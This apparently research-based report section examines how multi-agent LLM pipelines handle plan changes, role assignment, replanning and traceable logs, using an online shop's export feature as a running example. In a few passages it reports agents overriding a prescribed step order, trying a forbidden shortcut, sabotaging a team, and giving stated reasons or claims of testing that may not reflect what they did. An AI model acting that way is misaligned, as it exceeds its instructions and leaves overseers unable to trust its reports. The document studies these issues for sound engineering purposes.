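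The closest comparison is in TraceElephant, where one system, Magentic-One, has an orchestrator and a fixed set of specialists, and another, Captain-Agent, puts together a new team for each task. With the same diagnostic method and similar tasks, the results were almost identical:

| System | Agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, fixed roles | 67.0% | 30.8% |
| Captain-Agent, new team for each task | 67.1% | 30.6% |

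The systems differ in many other ways, and Magentic-One's orchestrator can change the plan during a run, so neither is a strict pipeline. Still, fixed roles alone brought no visible advantage.

Magentic-One's failures were concentrated in the early steps, when the orchestrator divides up the task. These were also the hardest to trace. The diagnostic method found 8% of the faulty steps that occurred in the first third of the timeline, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until several agents have acted on it, while a failed command is visible immediately. Captain-Agent's failures were more spread out, and the method found early and late ones about equally often.

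This matters for role handoff pipelines because they put planning first by design. Their handoffs can still help a diagnostician trace a failure back from the result, as they did in Luo and colleagues' method, but how much they help depends on the records kept at each step. If the planner of the export feature saved its specification without its reasons, the developer can find the sentence about delivery addresses and still not know why the planner wrote it.

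### What the law requires, and what a log can prove

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring once it is in use. Article 12 does not require the provider to work out which agent caused a failure. Other articles require providers and the organizations that use the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

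A good log can show that the export feature's reviewer received the code, ran a test with one customer per address and passed the work four minutes later. If the plan changed during the run, the log can also show which version each agent had. But this works only if the software wrote the entries itself and nobody could alter them afterward. An agent's statement that it ran a test doesn't prove that it did. The reviewer's written explanation doesn't prove why it passed the code either, since a model can give a reason that had little to do with its verdict. To find out whether a test with two customers at one address would have changed the outcome, the developer has to run that test.

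## What happens when the order of the task changes?

A plan can change after the agents have started work. Moving a step, adding a step and withdrawing a requirement affect different parts of the work, so a pipeline that handles one of these changes may fail at another.

### Three kinds of change

Suppose the online shop's reviewer checks new features for security after the executor writes the code, and the company now wants that review before any coding. The reviewer then has to work between the planner and the executor, with only a specification to read. It can notice that the specification identifies customers by delivery address, but not that the executor will later reuse an old search function with the same fault. Moving a step can therefore change which problems it can catch. If the company still wants the code checked, it needs another review after the executor writes it.

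A change can also add a step. When the executor discovers that orders from before 2020 have no item lists, someone has to rebuild the lists from old invoices, and no agent has that job. The export of old orders has to wait for the lists, but work on the account page button can continue. Removing a step causes trouble if a later agent needs its output. If the shop stops writing automated tests, for example, the reviewer has nothing to run.

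In the third case, a new requirement makes finished work obsolete. Suppose the code has passed review, and the manager then asks for one row per item instead of one row per order. The steps and their order stay the same, but the list of columns, the code that builds the rows and most of the tests are now wrong. The rule that customers may download only their own orders still holds. Someone has to decide which finished work to keep, but a pipeline of planner, executor and reviewer has no stage for that decision.

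### The cost of redoing work

Suppose a project's specification, design, code, tests and documentation take 1, 2, 6, 3 and 1 units of work, for a total of 13. At the end, the team finds that the design has to change. A pipeline that reruns everything from design onward repeats 2 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 12 units of work, almost as much as starting again.

A dependency graph may show that the change affects only one of three equally large code modules. The team then pays 2 for the design, 2 for the module, 1 for its tests and 1 for the documentation, or 6 units in total. The saving depends on when the team finds the problem:

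| Design change found after | Rerun everything from design onward | Rerun only the affected parts |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | 2 |
| Code | 8 | 4 |
| Tests | 11 | 5 |
| Documentation | 12 | 6 |

Finding the problem before anyone writes code saves 10 units even without a graph, while the graph saves 6 at most. This is a good reason to move a security review ahead of coding, provided the reviewer can find the problem in a specification.

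The lower figures also assume that the graph is complete. If a second module depends on the changed design and the graph lacks that link, the team does 6 units of rework instead of the required 9 and delivers a product with one module built for the old design.

Some pipelines already keep such links. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes a team of agents that works in several phases to turn requirements into formal models of a system, and records which parts of the models come from which requirement. A minor change to the requirements may mean rerunning only phases 4 and 5, while a fundamental one sends the team back to phase 2 or 3. The pipeline can't yet carry a developer's manual edits back to the requirements, so the links can go out of date.

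A language model can also help find the links. In *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis*, Etezadi and Abualhaija (2025) used one to predict which other requirements a change would affect. Their best version found 95.8% of the affected requirements, and an engineer had to review only 3.4% of the full set. However, it traced effects only between requirements, not from requirements to code.

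Rerunning a stage doesn't help if the agent still works from outdated input. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted a fault, such as polluted context or conflicting outputs, at the start of a chain of arithmetic steps carried out by Claude. The fault spoiled an average of 0.93 later stages in a three-stage chain and 4.67 in a seven-stage chain. The number grew partly because every stage in this task needs the previous result, whereas software projects have more independent parts. Retrying didn't repair these hidden faults because the agent met the same fault again. In a software project, an executor that reruns its stage with the old design in its prompt would have the same problem.

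### Moving a step in a coding agent's plan

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of a changed step order. It analyzed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, with four language models. The agent had to fix reported bugs, most of them from SWE-bench Verified (497 bugs). Its standard plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The plan is an instruction in the prompt, and no software enforces it.

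To measure whether a run keeps to the planned order, Liu and colleagues look at the step at which each phase first occurs. Order compliance is

*POC* = LIS(*i*<sub>1</sub>, …, *i*<sub>*m*</sub>) / *m*,

where *m* is the number of phases in the plan and *i*<sub>*k*</sub> is the position at which the *k*th planned phase first appears. LIS is the length of the longest increasing sequence that remains after leaving out some of the positions. In one run, navigation first appeared at step 5, reproduction at step 1, patching at step 8 and validation at step 10. The positions are 5, 1, 8 and 10, and the longest increasing sequence has three members (1, 8, 10), so the run scores 3/4.

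Skipping a phase also lowers the score, because a skipped phase has no position. An agent that only navigates and patches scores 0.5, even though it does both in the right order. Liu and colleagues therefore report order and also coverage, which is the share of planned phases that occur.

In the reordered plan, the agent had to patch the code before reproducing the bug, so the reproduction test would check the patch instead of helping to locate the fault. Devstral-small, a small model specialized in coding, largely kept its old order. In the runs that fixed the bug, it covered 99% of the planned phases but scored 0.75 for order. A run that follows the standard plan gets the same order score when it is scored against the new plan, because its phases are then in positions 1, 3, 2 and 4.

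DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigation to patching, as the new plan required, and fixed 196 bugs, compared with 191 under the standard plan. The gain is probably noise, because after the researchers accounted for variation between runs, the success rate was 38.3% with the standard plan and 38% with the reordered one.

DeepSeek-V3 may not have adapted much either. Its coverage and order scores under the new plan were almost identical (0.64 to 0.67), which suggests that it skipped about a third of the phases and did the rest in order. Without any plan, it mostly navigated and patched, so the new order was closer to what it did anyway.

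Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini fixed moderately fewer bugs with the reordered plan. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents override a prescribed order when another one suits them better. For Devstral-small, reproducing the bug first was probably better, but the experiment doesn't show whether the agent made a sensible decision or followed a habit learned in training. The difference matters when a company has a reason for the new order that the agent can't see, such as a rule that security review comes first.

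### Adding and removing steps

Liu and colleagues also added steps to the plan. In one version, the agent had to run the project's existing tests before navigating and again after validation. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already ran these tests without being told to, and their success rates fell only slightly. DeepSeek-V3's success rate fell more. The researchers suspect that the long test output at the start led it to fix the test environment instead of finding the bug. Adding a summary of the changes at the end made little difference to these three models. The fourth, DeepSeek-R1, produced malformed tool calls in 413 of its runs with the summary plan, so its results are weak evidence about planning.

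Removing steps did more damage. All four models fixed fewer bugs when the plan left out reproduction, and GPT-5 mini did much worse without validation. A plan with a missing step could be worse than no plan. With no plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small followed their usual workflow, in which they often reproduced the bug. When the plan omitted only the reproduction phase, they reproduced the bug less consistently.

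A replanning agent that drops a necessary step could therefore do more harm than one that gives no instructions. Still, the complete plan wasn't always best. Without a plan, the four models together produced 96 fixes that they had missed with the standard one, and 31 of these remained after the researchers accounted for variation between runs. In the cases the researchers inspected, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test and then repeatedly patch the code to satisfy it. The models may also have known some of the fixes from training.

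Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. After the task order changes, an orchestrator could similarly restate the current plan at every handoff. But the researchers tested reminders only with the standard plan, so it is unknown whether reminders would have made Devstral-small follow a new order.

All of these runs used a single agent. In a pipeline, an executor can't start coding before the reviewer has had its turn, but it can still fall back on its usual routine within its own turn. An executor asked only to comment on a specification may start writing code because that is what it usually does next.

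### Moving agents instead of steps

No published experiment appears to have reordered the dependent steps of a task while keeping a team's agents and tasks the same. The closest experiments change the turn order.

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, gave four agents 5,760 invented loan applications. The agents were a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager, all running on the same model. Each saw the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one decided. The researchers kept the prompts and applications fixed and ran all 24 possible orders with two models:

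| Model | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 36.4% | 95.4% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 71.5% | 93.2% | 83.1% |

Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. With large models, the agents agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time, so later agents hardly ever corrected the first. In Bajaj and colleagues' own results, the spread in approval rates shrank from 59 points to about 22 with larger models, which is evidence against their claim that larger models make teams more sensitive to order.

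The results show how many loans the teams approved, not how many decisions were correct, so they can't show which order is best. The four roles could also go in any order because none of them needed another's output. The shop's reviewer and executor can't be swapped, because a reviewer that goes first has no code to review.

*Everyone Contributes!* (2025) measured the accuracy of three language models of different sizes in all six possible orders, with each model seeing only part of the earlier work. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 78% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 66% to 95% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Almost all of that range came from the two orders in which the smallest model went last. The other four were within four points of one another on both tests. In Barrak's simple pipelines, too, the last model largely determined the score. When reordering the steps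 also changes which agent acts last, any change in quality may be due more to that agent than to the order of the steps.

### How often plans grow

A fixed plan is a bigger drawback when plans need to change often. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use*, Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried (2026) built a team of agents that operates ordinary desktop programs and websites. A manager divides the task into a dependency graph of subtasks, and up to four identical workers carry out those that are ready. After each subtask, the manager can add, cancel or rewrite others, or change what they depend on.

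The researchers recorded the size of the graph at the start and end of each task, and how often the manager changed it at least once:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Subtasks at start | Subtasks at end | Tasks with a changed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Desktop programs | 2.3 | 2.9 | 45.7% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Websites | 2.1 | 4.3 | 68.0% |
| WebTailBench | Less common web tasks | 2.3 | 4.2 | 73.5% |
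| Odysseys | Long web tasks | 6.0 | 7.6 | 74.5% |

Many of the new subtasks were second attempts. In a travel-planning task, for example, the manager sent workers to look up hotels and flights, and tried other sites when some searches were blocked. On Online-Mind2Web, where the average plan doubled in size, retries account for the growth. The user's goal stayed the same throughout, so these figures measure how often plans change because of what the agents encounter. They may overstate how often plans need to change, because the system sometimes prompted the manager for more ideas when workers were idle.

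Still, the changes seem to have helped. Koh and colleagues varied the number of times the manager could plan on 36 desktop tasks, with a small model as worker. The worker succeeded 25.0% of the time on its own and 27.8% with a fixed initial plan. The rate rose to 47.2% when the manager could plan up to five times and to 58.3% when it could plan up to ten times. The manager's cost rose from $0.08 to $0.46 per task.

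More attempts probably explain part of that gain, but they don't seem to explain all of it. The researchers compared the team with a single agent that could start over up to eight times and stopped as soon as the official grader marked its work correct. The team had no access to the grader, yet it was ahead for any given number of actions up to 200. However, 36 tasks is a small sample, and the manager was Claude Opus 4.6, a far stronger model than the worker.

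Replanning can also slow a team down. On Online-Mind2Web, where most tasks have to proceed step by step, the median time was 33.6 minutes for the team, compared with 18.5 for a single agent. On the long Odysseys tasks, the team was faster, with a median of 110 minutes compared with 162, because the workers could do more in parallel.

A system can replan less often than after every step. *AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested replanning after every step, the most frequent schedule, on a simulated robot arm that makes dumplings. The robot completed all 100 trials this way, compared with 70 of 100 with a fixed plan. The planner used ordinary rules and no language model. One step was set to fail 30% of the time, so a fixed plan with no second try could be expected to succeed about 70% of the time. The more informative result is that recovery took only 0.7 extra steps per trial.

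*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that estimates what its partner is doing and interrupts its own work to replan only when the partner's actions contradict that estimate. The setting is Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which agents often continue with an outdated plan long after their partner has visibly changed course. The agent needed at most about a tenth as many replans as simpler methods, and was less likely to continue with a task that no longer fitted its partner's. The equivalent in the shop's pipeline would be to call the planner back only when the executor finds something that contradicts the specification, such as the second database.

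### Late requirements and withdrawn ones

In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user keeps adding to a request. They ran 12 recent models, each as a single coding agent, on 61 software tasks with two to eight stages. The final requirements were the same in every version of a task. When the agents received all of them at the start, they completed 40.3% of the tasks. When the requirements arrived one stage at a time, they completed 51.6%, and 64.1% if the user also reported faults along the way.

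The apparent benefit of late requirements may come from how the stages were set up. An agent that received everything at once had a single session, while the others got a fresh turn for each stage and could concentrate on one addition. Each stage also came after the ones it depended on, whereas a real manager may ask last for the feature that everything else depends on.

Additions can still break earlier work, and the resulting failures can be hard to repair. When a request contained new information, the agents implemented it on the first try 77.3% of the time, but 11.4% of the requirements that had been working failed a later check. Once a stage had failed, two rounds of fault reports got all its requirements working in only 15.4% of cases. GPT-6 Astra had the highest completion rate with those reports, 72.1%. Even a selective rerun of the affected module should therefore end with the full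 set of tests, because the new work may have broken something the dependency graph marked as safe.

Every requirement in this benchmark stays in force until the end, so finished work never becomes obsolete. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that users later replaced or withdrew. Across 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the amount of outdated information in the conversation increased. The agents sometimes acted on parts of a request that the user had already withdrawn. When the system listed the requirements still in force before producing a result, the average score on one set of tasks rose from 0.367 to 0.467.

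For the export feature, this favors replacing "one row per order" in the specification over adding a correction further down. The old version belongs in the trace, where a developer can find it, not in the executor's input. Neither study used a team of agents, so the agent that received the change was also the one that had to adapt to it.

### Getting the news to every agent

One agent may know about a change while the others continue with the old plan. Kim, Agichtein and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *When the Plan Changes*. In one scenario, three agents are repairing a water network when the goal changes to delivering bottled water. Only one agent is notified, and it must adopt the new goal and tell the others. All three must still meet some of their earlier obligations. Other scenarios close a route, remove an agent, cut off communication or send a false order.

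The simulator records separately whether an agent received the notice, acknowledged it, adopted the goal and acted on it. To show why, the researchers constructed three runs with the same summary: the team failed, it completed no required tasks, and one agent acknowledged the change. In the first run, the agent that acknowledged the notice kept doing the old work. In the second, a teammate did the old work because it had never heard of the change. In the third, an agent tried to take a forbidden shortcut. Better message delivery would help only in the second run.

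The tests with a language model were small. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all three runs in which nothing changed, so its failures under a changed goal can't be blamed on the change. Kim and colleagues then gave the model a summary of its tasks and a shorter list of sensible actions, until it could handle stable goals. They put it in a team with two scripted agents and tried four ways of helping it with a new goal, each in the same four settings:

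| Help | Settings completed | Notices received |
|---|---|---|
| Task summary and shorter list of actions | 1 of 4 | 9 of 12 |
| The same, plus a general reminder to coordinate | 0 of 4 | 11 of 12 |
| The same, plus advice about routes | 0 of 4 | 11 of 12 |
| The same, plus a rule to notify both teammates before doing other work | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 |

In one setting, the agent without the rule sent its first notice a step earlier than the agent with it, but didn't get a notice to the other teammate before the deadline, and the team finished five of its six required tasks. The results suggest that a team needs to track who has been told, since with only a reminder to coordinate, more notices got through but the team didn't complete any setting. The test covered four settings with one small model, so it can't show how reliable the rule would be elsewhere.

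Timing also affected the results. A simple scripted team, with no language model, completed 24 of 36 disrupted runs within the normal deadline and 34 when given twice as long. A script that passed on notices more efficiently completed 35 within the normal deadline. A team can therefore fail because notices take too many turns to spread, even if every agent follows the correct procedure.

A role handoff pipeline has fewer agents to notify at any moment, but those that haven't acted yet may already have the old specification in their input. If the shop's manager asks for one row per item and only the executor is told, the reviewer will check the new code against the old specification and reject it for having too many rows. The executor may then change correct code back. To prevent this, the orchestrator can number each version of the specification, send the new version to both agents, and refuse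 any verdict that refers to the old one.

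## Do agents do better when they choose their own roles?

When the shop's executor found old orders without item lists, no agent had the job of rebuilding the lists. If agents could choose their own roles, one could look at the work so far and take on that job. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested such teams in about 25,000 runs and concluded that developers shouldn't assign roles to language-model agents in advance. But the most successful teams still had a fixed turn order.

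### Four ways to divide the work

Dochkina compared four main protocols, or sets of rules for coordinating agents. In a pilot, eight agents running on GPT-4.1-mini tried each protocol on the same tasks:

| Protocol | Who chooses the roles | What an agent knows when it starts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for all the others | Its assignment | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Each agent, in a fixed turn order | The finished work of all earlier agents | 0.724 |
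| Broadcast | Each agent, after a round of announcements | The roles the others intend to take | 0.510 |
| Shared | Each agent, all at the same time | Who did what in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

Under the Sequential protocol, each agent reads everything the earlier agents produced, then picks a role or skips the task. Dochkina compares this to a sports draft, where each team knows all the earlier picks. Under the Shared protocol, agents can't see what the others are doing, so several may take the same role.

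A separate judge model rated each result from 1 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for practical use. The score is the sum of the four ratings divided by 16, so it runs from 0.25 to 1.

The main comparison used teams of 16 agents and only the two best protocols. Each task had 10 to 20 steps across at least three fields, and later phases depended on earlier ones. One task was to plan a company's move to a stricter security system.

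| Model | Sequential | Coordinator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.767 | +14.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.829 | 0.738 | +12.4% |
| GLM-5 | 0.800 | 0.713 | +12.2% |

For Claude, this difference is 14 versus about 12.3 points out of 16. On the hardest tasks, where fictional executives made conflicting demands, Claude's Sequential teams scored 0.594.

### Free roles or finished work?

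The two protocols in the main comparison differ both in who chooses the roles and in what agents can see. Coordinator agents work in parallel and never see one another's results, while Sequential agents build on finished work. Dochkina attributes the Sequential protocol's success largely to agents seeing that work. The pilot supports this, because two of the three protocols that let agents choose their own roles did worse than the Coordinator.

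Like the agents in Dochkina's Sequential team, a planner, executor and reviewer act in a fixed order and read finished work. The 14% gain could therefore come entirely from features that a role handoff pipeline already has. The experiment doesn't include a Sequential team with assigned roles, which it would need to test whether letting agents choose their roles improves on such a pipeline.

The scoring adds some doubt because judge models may prefer longer answers, as Dochkina acknowledges, and a team that keeps adding to earlier work may well produce them. The tasks were also synthetic, and nobody carried out the plans to see whether they worked. A Sequential team is also slower, since 16 agents have to act one after another, while a coordinator's team needs only two stages.

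Eight agents came up with 5,006 different role names during the experiment. Dochkina treats this as a sign of flexible specialization, but two agents can do much the same work under different titles.

Other evidence counts against removing both the roles and the order. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had four models discuss hard test questions for four rounds in random speaking order and then vote. The teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member. They fell short even when they knew which member was the expert, because they tended to compromise between the expert's view and the others'. This tendency to compromise also limited the damage when one member tried to sabotage the team. Since no team had assigned roles, the study doesn't show that roles would have solved the problem. At Cursor, after agents without roles had avoided the difficult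 tasks, Lin concluded that the right amount of structure is "somewhere in the middle".

### Removed agents and changed priorities

Dochkina also disrupted teams of 32 agents by removing a random agent, removing the best-connected one, or replacing the model behind a quarter of the team. Quality recovered within one iteration each time. These teams connected every agent to every other instead of using the Sequential protocol, so the remaining agents could cover for a missing one. A pipeline that loses its only reviewer has no other agent in that role to take over.

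The experiment's design also lists shifts in regulations and priorities, which would be closer to a manager changing the specification. Dochkina reports no separate result for these shifts, so the recovery figures don't measure how well agents that choose their own roles adapt to a changed task.

### A capability threshold

In a smaller test with eight agents, Dochkina compared free and fixed roles more directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose 3.5%, from 0.574 with fixed roles to 0.594 with free ones, while GLM-5's fell 9.6%, from 0.574 to 0.519. Dochkina infers that self-organization helps only models capable enough to judge their own competence, reason in several steps and follow the protocol exactly.

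Yet GLM-5 gained 12.2% from the Sequential protocol, which also lets agents choose their roles. The two results are compatible because they have different baselines. The smaller test compared GLM-5 teams that chose their own roles with teams given fixed roles. The larger one compared Sequential teams with teams whose roles a GLM-5 coordinator had assigned, and a weaker model may divide up a task badly. The Sequential protocol also makes the choice easier because an agent can see which part of the work is still missing, and GLM-5 may be able to fill that gap even if it is poor at organizing itself from scratch.

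The threshold would then depend on the protocol as well as the model. Two models are too few to locate it, and Claude's gain is about a third of a point out of 16, with no significance test. The explanation isn't fully consistent either. Dochkina writes that models below the threshold sit out too often, but GLM-5 agents sat out only 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.6% for Claude.

Dochkina also notes that Claude scored 0.689 in an earlier experiment with structured teams and 0.875 under the Sequential protocol, and takes the increase as further evidence that structure limits strong models. DeepSeek's score fell from 0.978 to 0.829 between the same experiments. The experiments had different team sizes and tasks, so neither change is strong evidence about roles.

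The idea that stronger models need less structure is still plausible. Anthropic's removal of sprints is consistent with this idea, but that change loosened the order of steps and kept the roles.

### Deleting the roles from a pipeline

Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, ran the comparison that Dochkina's experiment lacks. They removed the role instructions from a planner, an executor and a reviewer, all running on the same model, but kept the turn order and the number of calls. Each agent received the same short prompt to continue the work and give its current best answer.

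Without role instructions, the agents usually each solved the problem in turn instead of inventing new roles. All three gave their own answers in at least 85% of first rounds, compared with at most 12% when they had role instructions. On competition math problems, the accuracy of the team's first submitted answers stayed about the same for two models and rose by five percentage points for the third, gpt-oss-120b.

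The teams differed more after a wrong first answer. Each team had up to six rounds, and whenever the third agent approved an answer, an outside evaluator that knew the solution marked it right or wrong and gave a hint. With the model gemma-4, the team without roles eventually solved 60.9% of the problems it had first got wrong, compared with 22.2% for the team with roles. Final accuracy was 92.1% without roles and 84.6% with them.

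The reviewer caused much of this gap by withholding approval. On problems it first got wrong, the role-based team submitted an average of 1.27 answers, compared with 3.20 for the other team. In 84 of 316 such runs, the role-based team submitted nothing and so received no hints. Yang and colleagues then kept the role instructions but submitted the team's answer every round, whatever the reviewer decided. On a subset of 400 problems, recovery rose from 19.8% to 61.3%.

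This suggests that the reviewer's control over submission is a more likely cause than the roles themselves, although the forced-submission test was a single run with one model. How much harm a strict reviewer does also depends on the outside check. The shop can run its automated tests as often as it likes, so its reviewer shouldn't be able to stop code from reaching them. If the outside check is a physician or a privacy officer, holding back weak work saves that person's time.

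Yang and colleagues also tried a stricter division of labor. They gave each agent a required output format, and the planner's format had no field for an answer. The software sent back any output that broke the format, and 8% to 17% of runs ran out of retries and never finished. When those runs are counted as failures, accuracy fell by 2.3 points for one model and didn't change significantly for the other two.

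### Which agent gets which role

A role description can be too vague to make much difference. *ExRole* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) derived roles from how agents had behaved in earlier runs. On questions that require several facts, teams with these learned roles gave exactly the right answer 31.5% of the time, compared with 20.0% for teams without roles. Hand-written roles did no better than having no roles. The learned roles came with extra training that rewarded useful turns, so the descriptions alone don't explain the gain. Changing only the role labels, without changing the model, didn't reliably improve the answers.

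Role choice matters more when the agents run on different models. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) reports that accuracy rose by up to 44% when each model had the role it was better at, and that swapping the same pair's roles could lower it by 36%. These strengths aren't always obvious. Lin found that GPT-5.2 was a better planner for coding projects than GPT-5.1-Codex, a model trained specifically for coding. A developer can find these strengths by testing both arrangements, but agents that pick their own roles would need accurate information about their own abilities.

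### Role changes with five obligations

Ge and Guo (2026), in *Roles with Rails*, let a team's roles change, but only if the team can still meet five obligations. For the shop's pipeline, these could rule out the following changes:

| Obligation | What has to stay true | A change it would block |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Some role covers each required skill | Removing the only agent that understands access rights |
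| Communication | Agents can use one another's messages | Adding a planner whose output the executor can't read |
| Validation | Something can still check a draft | Dropping the reviewer |
| Aggregation | One protected role makes the final decision | Letting two agents issue competing verdicts |
| Output format | The result fits the program that receives it | Returning an essay where that program expects "pass" or "fail" |

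The system, called SERO, learns its roles from 20 to 40 training tasks. After SERO answers a task, a small neural network proposes adding a role, removing one or leaving the team unchanged. The changed team answers the same task again. In the main phase of training, SERO keeps the change only if it satisfies the obligations and raises the score. SERO freezes the roles after training, so agents can't create a new one when they meet an unexpected problem such as the missing item lists.

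For each new task, SERO picks a few roles from this set. It considers how relevant a role is and how much it has contributed before, which Ge and Guo call credit. They estimate the credit of role *i* by leaving it out:

credit<sub>*i*</sub> = score with all roles − score without role *i*.

Setup roles act first, followed by specialists, checkers and the protected final role. Credit affects the order among the specialists.

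The table gives average scores on planning problems, olympiad questions and questions about tables. The "frozen" version had SERO's starting roles but couldn't change them.

| Model | Hand-designed team | Frozen roles | Random role changes | SERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.0 | 44.1 | 42.7 | 45.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 61.0 | 57.1 | 55.2 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.5 | 39.3 | 36.4 | 39.8 |

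SERO did best with two of the three models, but tests that removed one component at a time suggest that changing the roles contributed little. With Gemini, the full system solved 57.3% of the planning problems exactly. It solved 56.2% without role changes, 56.1% without protected roles, and only 44.1% without credit.

Preventing role changes lowered the score on the planning problems by about one point, but this drop is hard to interpret because the full SERO system never added or removed a role on those problems in that run, so both versions had the same roles to choose from. Freezing the roles lowered scores on the other two benchmarks by only 0.3 and 1.5 points. Each ablation was run once. Most of SERO's advantage on the planning problems seems to come from choosing and ordering existing roles well.

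Unchecked changes can hurt a team. The random version couldn't remove protected roles, but it kept its other changes without testing whether they helped. In one Qwen run, it solved 0.6% of the planning problems, compared with 13.7% for the frozen roles. Ge and Guo did not test the five obligations separately, so it is unclear from their experiment which one a team needs most.

### Fixed workflows and step-by-step choice

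Agents can also choose the order of steps. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using the same tools on 19 tasks. Some tools were ordinary programs, and others were calls to a language model that saw only the information needed for one part of the job, much like a narrow role. In the static version, a hand-written program called the tools in a fixed order. In the dynamic version, the model chose a tool, read the result and chose the next one.

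Both versions ran on DeepSeek-V3.1. The static workflow was more accurate on 12 tasks and the dynamic one on seven. These are some of the results, with costs per 100 examples:

| Task | Static accuracy | Dynamic accuracy | Static cost | Dynamic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about financial reports | 75% | 32% | $0.12 | $0.95 |
| Applying tax rules | 50% | 15% | $1.01 | $3.49 |
| Working with patient records | 87% | 69% | $0.64 | $0.65 |
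| Scheduling meetings in a calendar | 62% | 46% | $0.46 | $0.79 |
| Retail customer service | 52% | 56% | $4.75 | $7.03 |
| Working out dates | 84% | 93% | $0.28 | $0.99 |
| Math problems with tables | 90% | 97% | $0.07 | $0.69 |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 64% | 56% | $0.70 | $1.66 |

The static workflow was cheaper on every task. It did especially well where people already know the procedure, as with tax rules. The dynamic workflow did slightly better in customer service, where the right next step depends on what the customer says, but the difference is small enough that it could be chance.

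The comparison favors the static workflows, because the researchers spent about six weeks tuning them and gave the dynamic version a default prompt. Some of the dynamic version's failures were malformed tool calls, which a stronger model might avoid. In PDDLCoder, described earlier, the free step order won in every domain, so a fixed order is evidently worth keeping only if it is a good one.

A model can also write the workflow before the run. On three sets of story puzzles, Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro arrange the hand-made tools into a fixed program and improve it over five rounds. Its workflows averaged 73%, compared with 62% for the hand-written ones. The 73% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best round using the same questions they reported results on. On some other tasks, the learning methods produced ordinary code that solved the problems without calling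 a language model, so the team of specialized agents was unnecessary.

### Which parts of the structure to keep

The experiments loosened different parts of the structure, so they support keeping different things:

| Study | Roles | Order | Output format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dochkina | Unresolved, with no fixed-role version of the best protocol | Keep a turn order in which agents see finished work | Not tested |
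| Yang and colleagues | Optional when every agent can solve the whole problem | Same turn order in both teams | Loosen it if agents often break it |
| Ge and Guo | Keep a tested set and choose from it for each task | Let past contributions guide the turn order | Required in SERO, but not tested separately |
| Kumar and colleagues | Same specialized tools in both versions | Keep a well-tested step order for known procedures | Same in both versions |

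The evidence is strongest for turn order and weakest for assigned roles. For the shop, this favors keeping the sequence and the required fields but letting an agent take on a missing job, such as rebuilding the item lists.

Testing is an exception, because a tester's usefulness depends partly on not having seen the code. Under Dochkina's Sequential protocol, an agent reads all the earlier work before it picks a role, so one that decides to write tests has already read the code. In an experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, reading the code made models miss more of their own faults. The orchestrator therefore has to assign the tester's role in advance and withhold the code until the tests are written.

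## How can a pipeline change course and keep its records?

Suppose the executor is halfway through the order-history export when the manager asks for one row per item instead of one row per order. If the team carries on under the new instruction, a developer who later opens the trace may find code, tests and a verdict that refer to different versions of the request. To avoid this, the team has to record the change separately and work out what it affects.

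### The steps of a traceable change

A program can do part of the work at every step, but most steps also need judgment:

| Step | In the export pipeline | A program can | A model or person has to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the change | Save the manager's request and create version 2 of the specification | Refuse a change without a number and a source | Decide what the request means |
| Find dependent work | List the code, tests and verdict based on version 1 | Follow recorded links | Notice links that nobody recorded |
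| Mark it stale | Block the release of the old code | Stop other agents from using it | Settle doubtful cases |
| Revise the plan | Add a step that looks up the items in each order | Reject circular dependencies and requirements without a task | Choose the new steps |
| Reassign owners | Give the new step to the executor | Check that every step has an owner with the right access | Judge who can do it well |
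| Recheck | Test the new rows, and test again that customers see only their own orders | Run the tests and refuse a verdict on an old version | Judge what the tests don't cover |
| Keep old versions | Store version 1 with the work based on it | Prevent anyone from editing or deleting it | – |

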